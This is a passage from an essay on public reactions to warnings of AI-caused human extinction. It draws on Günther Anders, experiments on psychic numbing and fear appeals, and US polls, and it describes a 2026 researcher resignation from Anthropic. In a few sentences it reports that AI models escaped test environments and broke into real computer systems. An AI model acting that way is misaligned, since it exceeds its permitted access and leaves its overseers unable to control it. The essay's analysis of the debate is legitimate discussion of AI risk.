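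The script fits people who promise a paradise better than people who predict extinction, because someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone expects neither rescue nor paradise. Anders had noticed the same absence in the nuclear threat, which is why he called it an apocalypse without a kingdom. Resembling scripture also doesn't make a danger imaginary, since nuclear war resembles the Book of Revelation at least as closely as an AI takeover does, and the missiles are real. The 200 failed predictions, like the false alarms that Landau-Taylor lists, are little evidence against a forecast that gives a mechanism.

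Bareis and colleagues found something closer to Promethean shame in their review of academic papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, as in Alan Turing's imitation game and later matches between machines and human champions. Bareis and colleagues object that this judges both people and machines by an engineer's idea of capability and then makes them competitors. Some papers also attribute an inner life to future AI. In one that Bareis and colleagues cite, Harvey expects AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality".

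A writer who assumes without argument that a machine is conscious or has unlimited power is probably writing from reverence. But the standard argument for extinction requires neither assumption, and a critic has to answer it whatever its author feels about machines.

### Fear as advertising

Critics who call the warnings a sales pitch explain them through capitalism, which Dawsey thinks Anders neglected, without relying on a theory of shame. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are considering stock market listings that could value them at around a trillion dollars. Companies that ask for so much money need to appear to be selling something immensely powerful, and saying that their technology could end civilization makes it sound that way. The critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy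 the World*, also argues that stories of escaping AI agents generate press and impress investors.

Richard Seymour makes a more careful version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that the insiders believe what they say, but he thinks their belief is useful to the companies, because if AI is very dangerous, conscientious people should build it before unscrupulous people do. Such fears were part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes the same attitude in technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

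Even AI executives make the accusation. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports Altman's complaint about how Anthropic presented Mythos, a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. Altman evidently thinks that fear can sell AI, but his remark is weak evidence about the extinction warnings because he runs Anthropic's main competitor and was talking about hacking.

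Whether it does is less clear. Serazio has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, and the themes he reports are empowerment and efficiency. The companies show people organizing a book club or writing a fan letter, which is what one would expect if customers disliked the idea of a product that might kill them. Investors may react differently. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that extinction talk had caused the boom in investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. They add that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation.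 (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, so the critics are not the only ones to face a question about motives.)

They also cite a 2024 whistleblower complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that used danger as advertising would seem to have no reason to do this, though it might well like vague talk about the power of future systems but not specific reports about the one it is selling now.

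The strongest evidence against the marketing charge is that many people with nothing to sell have given the same warning. Yudkowsky published his chapter in 2008, when no company had a product it could promote with such fears. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, mainly to criticize it freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Academics and other outsiders signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside the executives. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI Impacts survey of thousands of authors at a leading machine learning conference, in which about 40 percent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a probability above 10 percent.

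These people have interests too. A researcher gains standing if the public thinks the field could decide humanity's fate, and somebody who resigns with a warning gets attention. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and says that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators. But that would be a reason to ignore all insiders, including those who are not worried. The marketing charge explains fairly well why companies tolerate the warnings and sometimes repeat them, but not where the warnings came from or why people outside the companies agree with them.

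### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

The second charge is that while people worry about extinction, they neglect the harm AI is already doing, such as spreading false information or misidentifying black people in police searches. A 2023 editorial in Nature made this charge, saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Marcus (2026) repeats it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* while defending Coxon against personal attacks, so a critic can make the charge without questioning anyone's motives. But the two charges are linked, because one way companies could profit from extinction talk is by drawing regulators' attention away from the products they sell today.

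In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether this happens to readers. They ran three preregistered survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited online. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

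The extinction headlines made people take extinction somewhat more seriously. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall, and in the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

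One contrary result came from the second study, in which participants who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no such drop in the larger third study, so the earlier one was probably due to chance.

This is good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry and directs it at whichever danger is in the headlines. It is weaker evidence about years of coverage, because participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away. Participants could also give every danger the highest score, while editors and legislators have to choose because front-page space and parliamentary time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field,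 makes the same reservation and considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation unsettled.

The limited evidence about legislators comes mostly from California. Bareis and colleagues write that the state's bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models was regarded as a prototype for national law. Critics blamed such proposals for steering American debate toward speculative threats. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 but signed several others that year on deepfakes and other current problems. Swoboda and colleagues cite these decisions, along with President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, as evidence that politicians had not neglected current problems. One state and one order are too little evidence to settle the question, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs between current and future risks are real. For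 example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

### A suspect motive and a real danger

Even if the critics are right about motives, and everyone who warns of extinction is selling something or is in awe of machines, the danger could still be real. A roofer who says a roof is about to collapse wants the job, but the owner can check his claim by looking at the beams. Motives matter more when people can't check for themselves and have to take an expert's word, as most of the public does with AI. Then it is reasonable to give less weight to a company's estimate and to look for people who would lose by saying the same thing. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real even when the warning is an advertisement.

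Anders would not have seen a conflict between the two ideas. In the introduction to his 1956 book, he treats the "transformation or liquidation" of people by their own products as a single urgent question. Schwarz, writing for Political Theology Network, follows him in arguing that once people count as mere parts of a technical system, it becomes easier to kill the ones it does not need.

He also connects the two directly in the essay on shame. He says that people now treat machines as gifted children whose talents it would be immoral to suppress, and he calls the hydrogen bomb the prodigy among them. He thought much of the anger at people who protested against the bomb arose because they wanted to stunt its development. If he was right, reverence for a machine makes people less willing to stop it and is no evidence that the machine is harmless.

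## Do large numbers of deaths leave people unmoved, and does fear help?

Anders built his account of human feeling from introspection, newspaper stories and the cases of a few pilots. Psychologists' later experiments on thousands of people bear on two of his claims: that feeling fails as the number of victims grows, and that people who feel enough fear will act.

### Numbing in Hiroshima and in the laboratory

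The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton developed his idea of psychic numbing in the 1960s, while interviewing survivors of the atomic bombings for his book *Death in Life*. Michigan Public (2023) quotes him as saying he "was not prepared for the things I heard". Survivors said they had very quickly stopped feeling anything. Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* reproduces a passage in which he applies the idea to Americans and argues that refusing to feel any guilt about Hiroshima had harmed them greatly.

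The survivors' numbness differs somewhat from what Anders meant by apocalypse blindness. The survivors saw the dead and shut off a feeling that would have overwhelmed them, which helped them keep going. Anders was describing people who had seen nothing and never had the feeling. Lifton's Americans are a closer match, but he attributes their numbness to guilt rather than to a limit on what anyone can feel. Interviews in one devastated city also can't show whether a thousand deaths move people more than a hundred do.

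*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) tested a less emotional kind of numbing, called psychophysical numbing. The idea comes from a nineteenth-century finding that people notice a change in what they sense only if it is large enough compared with what is already there. A second candle makes a dark room visibly brighter, for example, but a hundred-and-first makes no noticeable difference. If people respond to deaths in the same way, they should care less about saving a given number of lives when many more are in danger.

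In one study, 162 students in Oregon read about Rwandan refugees who were dying for lack of clean water. A small country could send a plane with purifying equipment, which would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.5 for a camp of 11,000 refugees and at 4.5 for a camp of 250,000. They chose to send the plane to the small camps 93 percent of the time and to the large ones 59 percent. (These figures leave out students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp.)

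Another 165 students imagined that they ran a medical foundation and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two thirds set a higher number when the disease killed more people. In that group, the median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. A foundation that followed those medians would pay to save 10,000 people a year from the first disease but refuse to pay to save 50,000 from the second. But when the same students ranked three treatments side by side and were told how many lives each would save, they most often chose the one that saved the most people.

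In the remaining, smaller study, 54 students weighed help for a refugee camp against programs for roads or jobs, and they favored the refugees slightly more when the camp was small. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated this study and the one about the plane with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane result held up both times, but the refugee camp result reversed in all three attempts, with participants preferring to save a smaller proportion of a larger camp. Psychophysical numbing therefore seems to occur in some settings, but it is not universal.

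This finding also differs slightly from what Anders claimed. The experiments keep the number of people saved the same and change the number in danger. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, concludes that people protect a life vigorously when it is the only one at risk, and value it less when it is one of many. Someone can be inconsistent in this way and still be far more troubled by a large disaster than by a small one.

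### Birds, and a girl called Rokia

The best-known evidence that people ignore numbers comes from a survey about migrating waterfowl. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to base their claims for damages partly on surveys of what people would pay to prevent such harm, and hired a team of economists to examine the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) describe asking shoppers at two Atlanta malls for the most their households would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to put nets over ponds of waste oil where the birds die.

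Some of the shoppers read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. Each group gave about 285 answers. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds made no statistically detectable difference to the offers.

This result is striking, but there are several reasons not to build much on it. The questionnaire also told shoppers that the dying birds made up "much less than 1 percent" of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl in the version with the fewest deaths, and about 2 percent in the version with the most. People who cared mainly about whether the population would survive had little reason to pay more to prevent the larger number of deaths. The finding suited Exxon, which was facing a large bill, though one of the economists later wrote that the company had put no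 pressure on the team. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to such criticism, the economist Richard Carson counted more than 30 other tests that compared separate groups of respondents, and disputed that surveys of this kind are generally insensitive to scale. Someone who is indifferent to how many ducks die might also still care a great deal about how many people die.

For *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic approached 121 people who were sitting alone in a student center in Pennsylvania and paid them $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey. Each person then received a letter about hunger in Africa and an envelope for a donation to the charity Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. The other had statistics, such as three million hungry people in Zambia and more than 11 million in need of food in Ethiopia.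 People gave an average of $2.83 after receiving the letter about Rokia and $1.17 after receiving the one with statistics.

Small and colleagues also tried to correct the inconsistency. Half of the participants first read a short explanation that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. This reduced the average gift for Rokia to $1.36 but hardly changed the average gift for the statistical victims, which was $1.26. In a later experiment, 165 people did a short exercise before reading the letter. Some solved arithmetic problems, and others wrote down what they felt when they heard words such as "baby". Writing down feelings led to larger gifts for Rokia than arithmetic did, but it made no difference to the gifts for the statistical victims.

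If these results are right, they count against Anders's commandments. He wanted people to stretch their feeling until it matched the number of their victims, but here an exercise in feeling helped only the one victim whom participants could already picture. The exercise took only a few minutes, though, and Anders was thinking of a lifelong discipline. The experiment is also weaker evidence about feeling than its fame suggests. Participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, and in the first study Small and colleagues found no significant difference in these ratings between Rokia and the statistics, although donations did differ.

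Even the difference in giving is now in doubt, which makes the Rokia experiment a poor basis for a theory of human feeling. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated it with 1,004 people and hypothetical donations, and found no advantage for the identified victim. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed and gives the size of the effect as zero to three decimal places. This was not an exact repetition, because participants gave no real money. However, Maier and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2016 collection of 41 earlier results. The average effect there was already small, and it almost disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

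### Concern for 1, 10 and 100,000 deaths

A small calculation shows what kind of numbing Anders needed. Suppose that concern grows as the number of deaths raised to some power:

concern = (number of deaths)^β

If β is 1, every death counts equally. If β lies between 0 and 1, each further death adds something, but less than the one before. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the magnitude of wars from their death tolls, and their answers fitted a β of 0.32. (They add that a war with nine times the deaths therefore seemed about three times as great. An exponent of 0.32 gives only twice as great.) Judging the size of a war is not the same as being moved by it, but the figure will do as an illustration. With concern for a single death set at 1, the results are:

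| Deaths | Total concern | Concern per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 40 | 0.0004 |

Concern per death falls by a factor of 2,500, as steep a drop as any Anders described, but total concern rises to 40 times its starting value. Anders claimed that a person can repent one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people causes no difficulty at all. For that to be true, total concern (the middle column) would have to fall as deaths increase, but it rises for every β between 0 and 1.

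Some psychologists think that compassion does fall as the number of victims rises. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes this from compassion that only levels off. But one of the findings it relies on is that people are less willing to help a fixed number of victims when many others also need help, which again concerns the background and not the total. The evidence is least secure for a fall in compassion, the version of numbing that Anders needed most.

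Anders could drop his claim that the hindrance shrinks as the deed grows, and say instead that it grows far too slowly. This weaker claim is better because it fits more of the evidence and still supports his point about the bomb. If the curve is roughly right, someone needs a reason only 40 times as good to destroy a city as to kill one person, and governments at war can usually find such a reason.

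The curve also depends on how the information is presented. In the experiment on wars, β rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when participants saw the same casualties expressed as deaths per day, which removed nearly all of the numbing. Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, suggests that numbing arises because people judge each death toll against the others they know of. Since most deadly events kill few people, small tolls are easy to tell apart and large ones are hard to distinguish. His model predicts that people in countries used to mass deaths will respond differently from people in Britain. If he is right, the limit comes from experience rather than human nature. Anders allowed for this possibility when he wrote that feelings have a history.

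The participants in these experiments decided whether to help strangers they had done nothing to harm, so they were not in the position of the bomber's crew. Anders was asking what stops people from killing, and a person who ignores a letter about famine might still refuse to cause a famine. The experiments also do not test mediality, because every participant saw the whole choice and made it alone. To test mediality, researchers would have to divide a harmful task among several people and see whether each became more willing to do a share.

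### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to find out what people think is bad about human extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a version of it with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks these from best to worst in that order. The question is whether the step from the first to the second is worse than the step from the second to the third. Parfit thought the final step was much worse, because it would also end humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

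He was right about most people. Among participants who put the outcomes in the expected order, 23 percent in Britain and 19 percent in the United States thought the final step was the worse one. Schubert and colleagues then changed the question for other groups, 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States altogether.

| Version of the question | Britain: final step is worse | United States: final step is worse |
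|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe sterilizes people and kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The majority's answer in the top row can be explained with or without numbing. With the exponent from the wars, the first 80 percent of deaths would produce 93 percent of the total concern and the rest only 7 percent. But someone who counted every death equally would also find the first step worse, by 80 to 20. Both approaches would lead to the majority's answer because they count only the people killed, and that answer leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

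The short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share of participants in both countries who thought extinction uniquely bad. This supports Anders's commandment to widen one's sense of time more than it supports his theory. If the end of mankind were too large to think about, a few sentences should not have changed so many answers. Anders could reply that the participants changed their judgment without feeling anything new, and Schubert and colleagues did not measure whether their feelings changed.

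It would also be unfair to call the majority blind. Some philosophers hold that nobody is harmed by never having been born, and on that view the deaths are most of what is bad about extinction. People who work on reducing the risk of extinction consistently gave the opposite answer to the majority's. The two groups may therefore disagree about what would be lost as well as how likely extinction is.

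In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans how likely humanity is to go extinct this century. The median answer was 5 percent, or 400 million expected deaths among people alive now. When asked about extinction alone, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

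Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent among 143 people in China. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a single city of a million people, which was meant to make the larger stakes of extinction obvious. This group set the required likelihood at 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the others, but gave extinction no more priority over schools or hospitals. In a test with 568 people, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying a disaster's probability by its size did not raise extinction's priority either.

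This is the best recent evidence for something like Anders's gap between knowledge and conscience. People stated a high risk, lowered their own threshold for acting on it, and then did not change their priorities. A more mundane explanation is that many people find probabilities hard, and someone who answers "5 percent" may mean little more than "probably not". In that case, they had no firm belief that could have failed to move them.

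People also make mistakes about extinction that come from poor arithmetic rather than a lack of feeling, and imagining extinction more vividly would not correct them. To survive, mankind has to get through every danger it faces, so the chances multiply. If it has a 90 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 50 percent chance of surviving another, it has a 45 percent chance of surviving both. Raising the 90 percent to 100 increases this to 50 percent, but raising the 50 percent to 60 increases it to 54 percent. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025) reports that, in experiments with 2,072 people, participants put too little into protecting against the dangers that mankind was less likely to survive.

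These surveys all concern extinction in general. For AI, the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that extinction warnings change people's beliefs, but only slightly.

### When fear leads to action

Anders told his readers to have the courage to be afraid, and expected their fear to drive them into the streets. Most research on frightening messages is about health. The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (2015) by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples from 127 papers, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, messages designed to frighten people moved their attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which means that about 61 percent of the people who received such a message scored above the midpoint of the comparison group.

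The effect is modest but real, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear made things worse. This counts against the officials who wanted to protect the public from films like *On the Beach*. It also gives Anders some support, since frightened people generally did more.

Two of the review's other findings fit Anders's approach less well. Frightening messages worked better when they also told people that they could do what the message recommended and that it would help, but Anders was vague about what an ordinary reader should do on any given day. The messages also worked better when they asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than when they asked for something people have to keep doing. Anders wanted restraint that people renew every day.

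A 1965 experiment shows how much instructions can matter. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklet made students more favorable to vaccination but no more likely to get the injection. Some students also received a campus map with the health center marked and a suggestion to plan when they would go. Of these, 28 percent got the injection, compared with 3 percent of those who had only the booklet, although nearly all of them must already have known where the health center was. Even the milder booklet described a dangerous disease, so the experiment doesn't show that fear is useless.

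The communication researcher Kim Witte explains such results by saying that a frightened person has to deal with both the danger and the fear. People who believe they can do something about the danger try to reduce it, while those who don't may try to reduce their fear instead, by changing the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. The strongest version of Witte's theory predicts that fear without a remedy will backfire, but Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find this. Witte's account is very close to Anders's own principle that what I cannot do does not concern me. If that principle is right, Anders put his remedy in the wrong order. He asked people to enlarge their fear first and expected action to follow, but people may need to see something they can do before they will let themselves be afraid.

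A smoker who heeds a health warning and quits protects their lungs without anyone else's cooperation. Nobody can protect themselves from nuclear war this way, so the review's average probably overstates what a warning about human extinction can achieve.

The nearest thing to a national trial of Anders's advice was *The Day After*, a television film that shows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before, during and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. It showed them individual people rather than a number of deaths, which is roughly what Anders wanted people to imagine for themselves. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman compared people's answers from before and after the broadcast, and found that it did more to make viewers think about nuclear war than to change their opinions about policy. The film's effect is hard to isolate,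 because people chose whether to watch and the publicity also reached those who didn't. But the result is what one would expect from a film that makes a danger vivid without suggesting anything viewers could do about it.

One viewer with great power to act was President Ronald Reagan, who saw the film a few weeks early and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. American missiles began to arrive in West Germany the next month, and four years later Reagan signed the treaty that removed them. Anders would have approved of Reagan's distress but been appalled by his commitment to deterrence. Fear made the subject urgent for Reagan, but it did not determine whether he would build weapons or scrap them.

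Fear of AI may lead someone to want to stop the technology or to make sure that the right people build it first. How people picture the world ending may matter as much as how afraid they are. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent threats such as AI or ignore them.

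Hoes and Gilardi asked their participants only to rate dangers, so their experiments can't show whether extinction headlines lead to action. A warning about AI faces two obstacles that a leaflet about tetanus does not. First, many of its readers doubt the danger. In an online study that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, most participants disagreed with extreme negative views of AI. Second, readers who accept the danger may see no role for themselves in preventing it. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 92 percent of Americans believed that humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction. But when asked who could make a meaningful difference, participants rated governments 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0.

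People who think this way have little reason to dwell on even a vivid warning. They might respond better to one that names a bill and the legislator who will vote on it. Employees of AI companies are in a different position because they can refuse a project or report a danger. Anders's commandments didn't quite give anyone a definite action to take, but his proposal for a product strike gives these employees one.

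## How AI extinction warnings have been received

Warnings of extinction from AI first reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023, when an open letter asking for a pause in AI development attracted more than 30,000 signatures, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk. Public discussion of the subject then faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how people stopped talking about the end of the world and began using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties.

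In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that the present course of AI development will almost certainly end in human extinction. The book evidently did not bring back the attention that the risk had received in 2023, since the Centre was still asking in March 2026 why nobody talked about the risk any more.

Researchers who resigned with a warning drew only modest audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their posts on X. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his post warning that "the world is in peril" had about one million views after two days. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked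 the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment. Seven months after Sharma's post, another post with much the same message reached 150 million views.

### What people told pollsters

The polling company YouGov has the longest series of results for a single question, which asks how concerned people are, if at all, that AI will end the human race. It first asked this in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more. Other pollsters have asked how likely or how serious the danger is. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News survey, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's own poll, and The Express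 Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports one for Politico. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Americans surveyed | Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% | YouGov |
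| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | Same | 43% | YouGov |
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
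| 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Only the first four rows form a trend. Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered, though the recovery is less certain than the fall. YouGov found 37 percent concerned in March 2025 and 43 percent in June, with a margin of error of about 4 points for the June poll. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 5.7 points (4 times the square root of 2), which the six-point rise barely exceeds.

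American concern about nuclear war also rose and fell, and Boyer attributed its collapse after 1963 partly to the test ban treaty. In 2024, AI systems were improving and no treaty limited how powerful they could become. People who became less worried about AI that year had less reason to than Americans in 1964, unless they had concluded from a year of using chatbots that the warnings were exaggerated.

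The results in the other rows depend heavily on wording. The pollsters surveyed different groups and offered different answer choices, and somebody who sees a "moderate risk" may well not think extinction "likely". The polls therefore don't show that belief in AI extinction halved between October 2025 and June 2026 and then more than doubled by September.

YouGov's question is ambiguous, as a commenter notes in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Respondents may take "How concerned are you?" to mean how much they worry, given how likely they think the outcome is, or how bad the outcome would be. On the second reading, almost anyone could answer "very".

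YouGov tested some of these effects in a second poll of 1,000 people in April 2023. The first poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. The second left this out and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, yet 46 percent were again concerned about it. But only 43 percent were concerned about human extinction in general, whereas 66 percent were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons. This makes little sense as a judgment of risk, since nuclear extinction is one kind of extinction. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters, who thought a more detailed disaster more probable than a less detailed one.

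In the same poll, 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 37 percent of those who never did. The people most used to AI were therefore the most worried, whereas Anders feared that people could get used to anything. However, younger people were also more worried than older people, so age may explain some of the difference.

The September 2026 polls do not establish what people fear. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent more about autonomous AI. Much of the concern about human survival may therefore be about terrorists or governments rather than a superintelligence that escapes control.

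Concern about AI ending humanity now differs more by political affiliation than it did in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that year. By September 2026 the figure for liberals had risen to 61 percent, while conservatives stood at 44 percent. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

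### Agreement without priority

In a poll of voters by The Argument, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not list AI.

September's warnings did not make AI voters' top concern. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a survey of 1,119 adults conducted from 8 to 12 October by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center. Respondents could name several issues as among the most important for their vote, and 85 percent named the economy, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) also puts the economy, health care and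 Iran in the lead, and YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) describes what worried people most that month. The 35 percent for AI is substantial, but it includes people thinking of jobs, electricity bills or deepfakes rather than extinction.

Nuclear war once ranked much higher among public concerns than AI does now. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans called war the nation's most urgent problem. Both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs, and the government was building shelters and tracking fallout, so the danger was part of daily life in a way that extinction from AI still isn't. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, says AI is a low priority because the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

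This may be the gap between knowledge and conscience that Anders described. But if neither candidate in an election has a plan for AI, voters who fear extinction have no reason to base their vote on that fear. "Likely" also doesn't specify when, and someone who expects extinction in 200 years can sensibly put more immediate concerns, such as rent, first. A better test would be to ask people who expect extinction within their lifetimes to choose between two candidates who disagree about AI.

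In May 2026 the blogger newellstreet wrote in *On AI Doom* that people were increasingly aware of the threat "but not emotionally affected by it", and predicted that it would be one of the top political issues within a year. Five months later, AI was on the list of issues but not near the top.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about four months working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He had spent three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic. On X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His audience was ready for such a claim. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies had announced during the summer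 that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

Coxon's colleagues responded that night. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend). Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

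If Marks is right, this supports what Anders wrote about the division of labor, which should leave people who see the whole project the most alarmed, against his claim that those at the top are as blind as everyone else. (Senior staff at Anthropic may also be senior because they joined early, out of concern about safety.)

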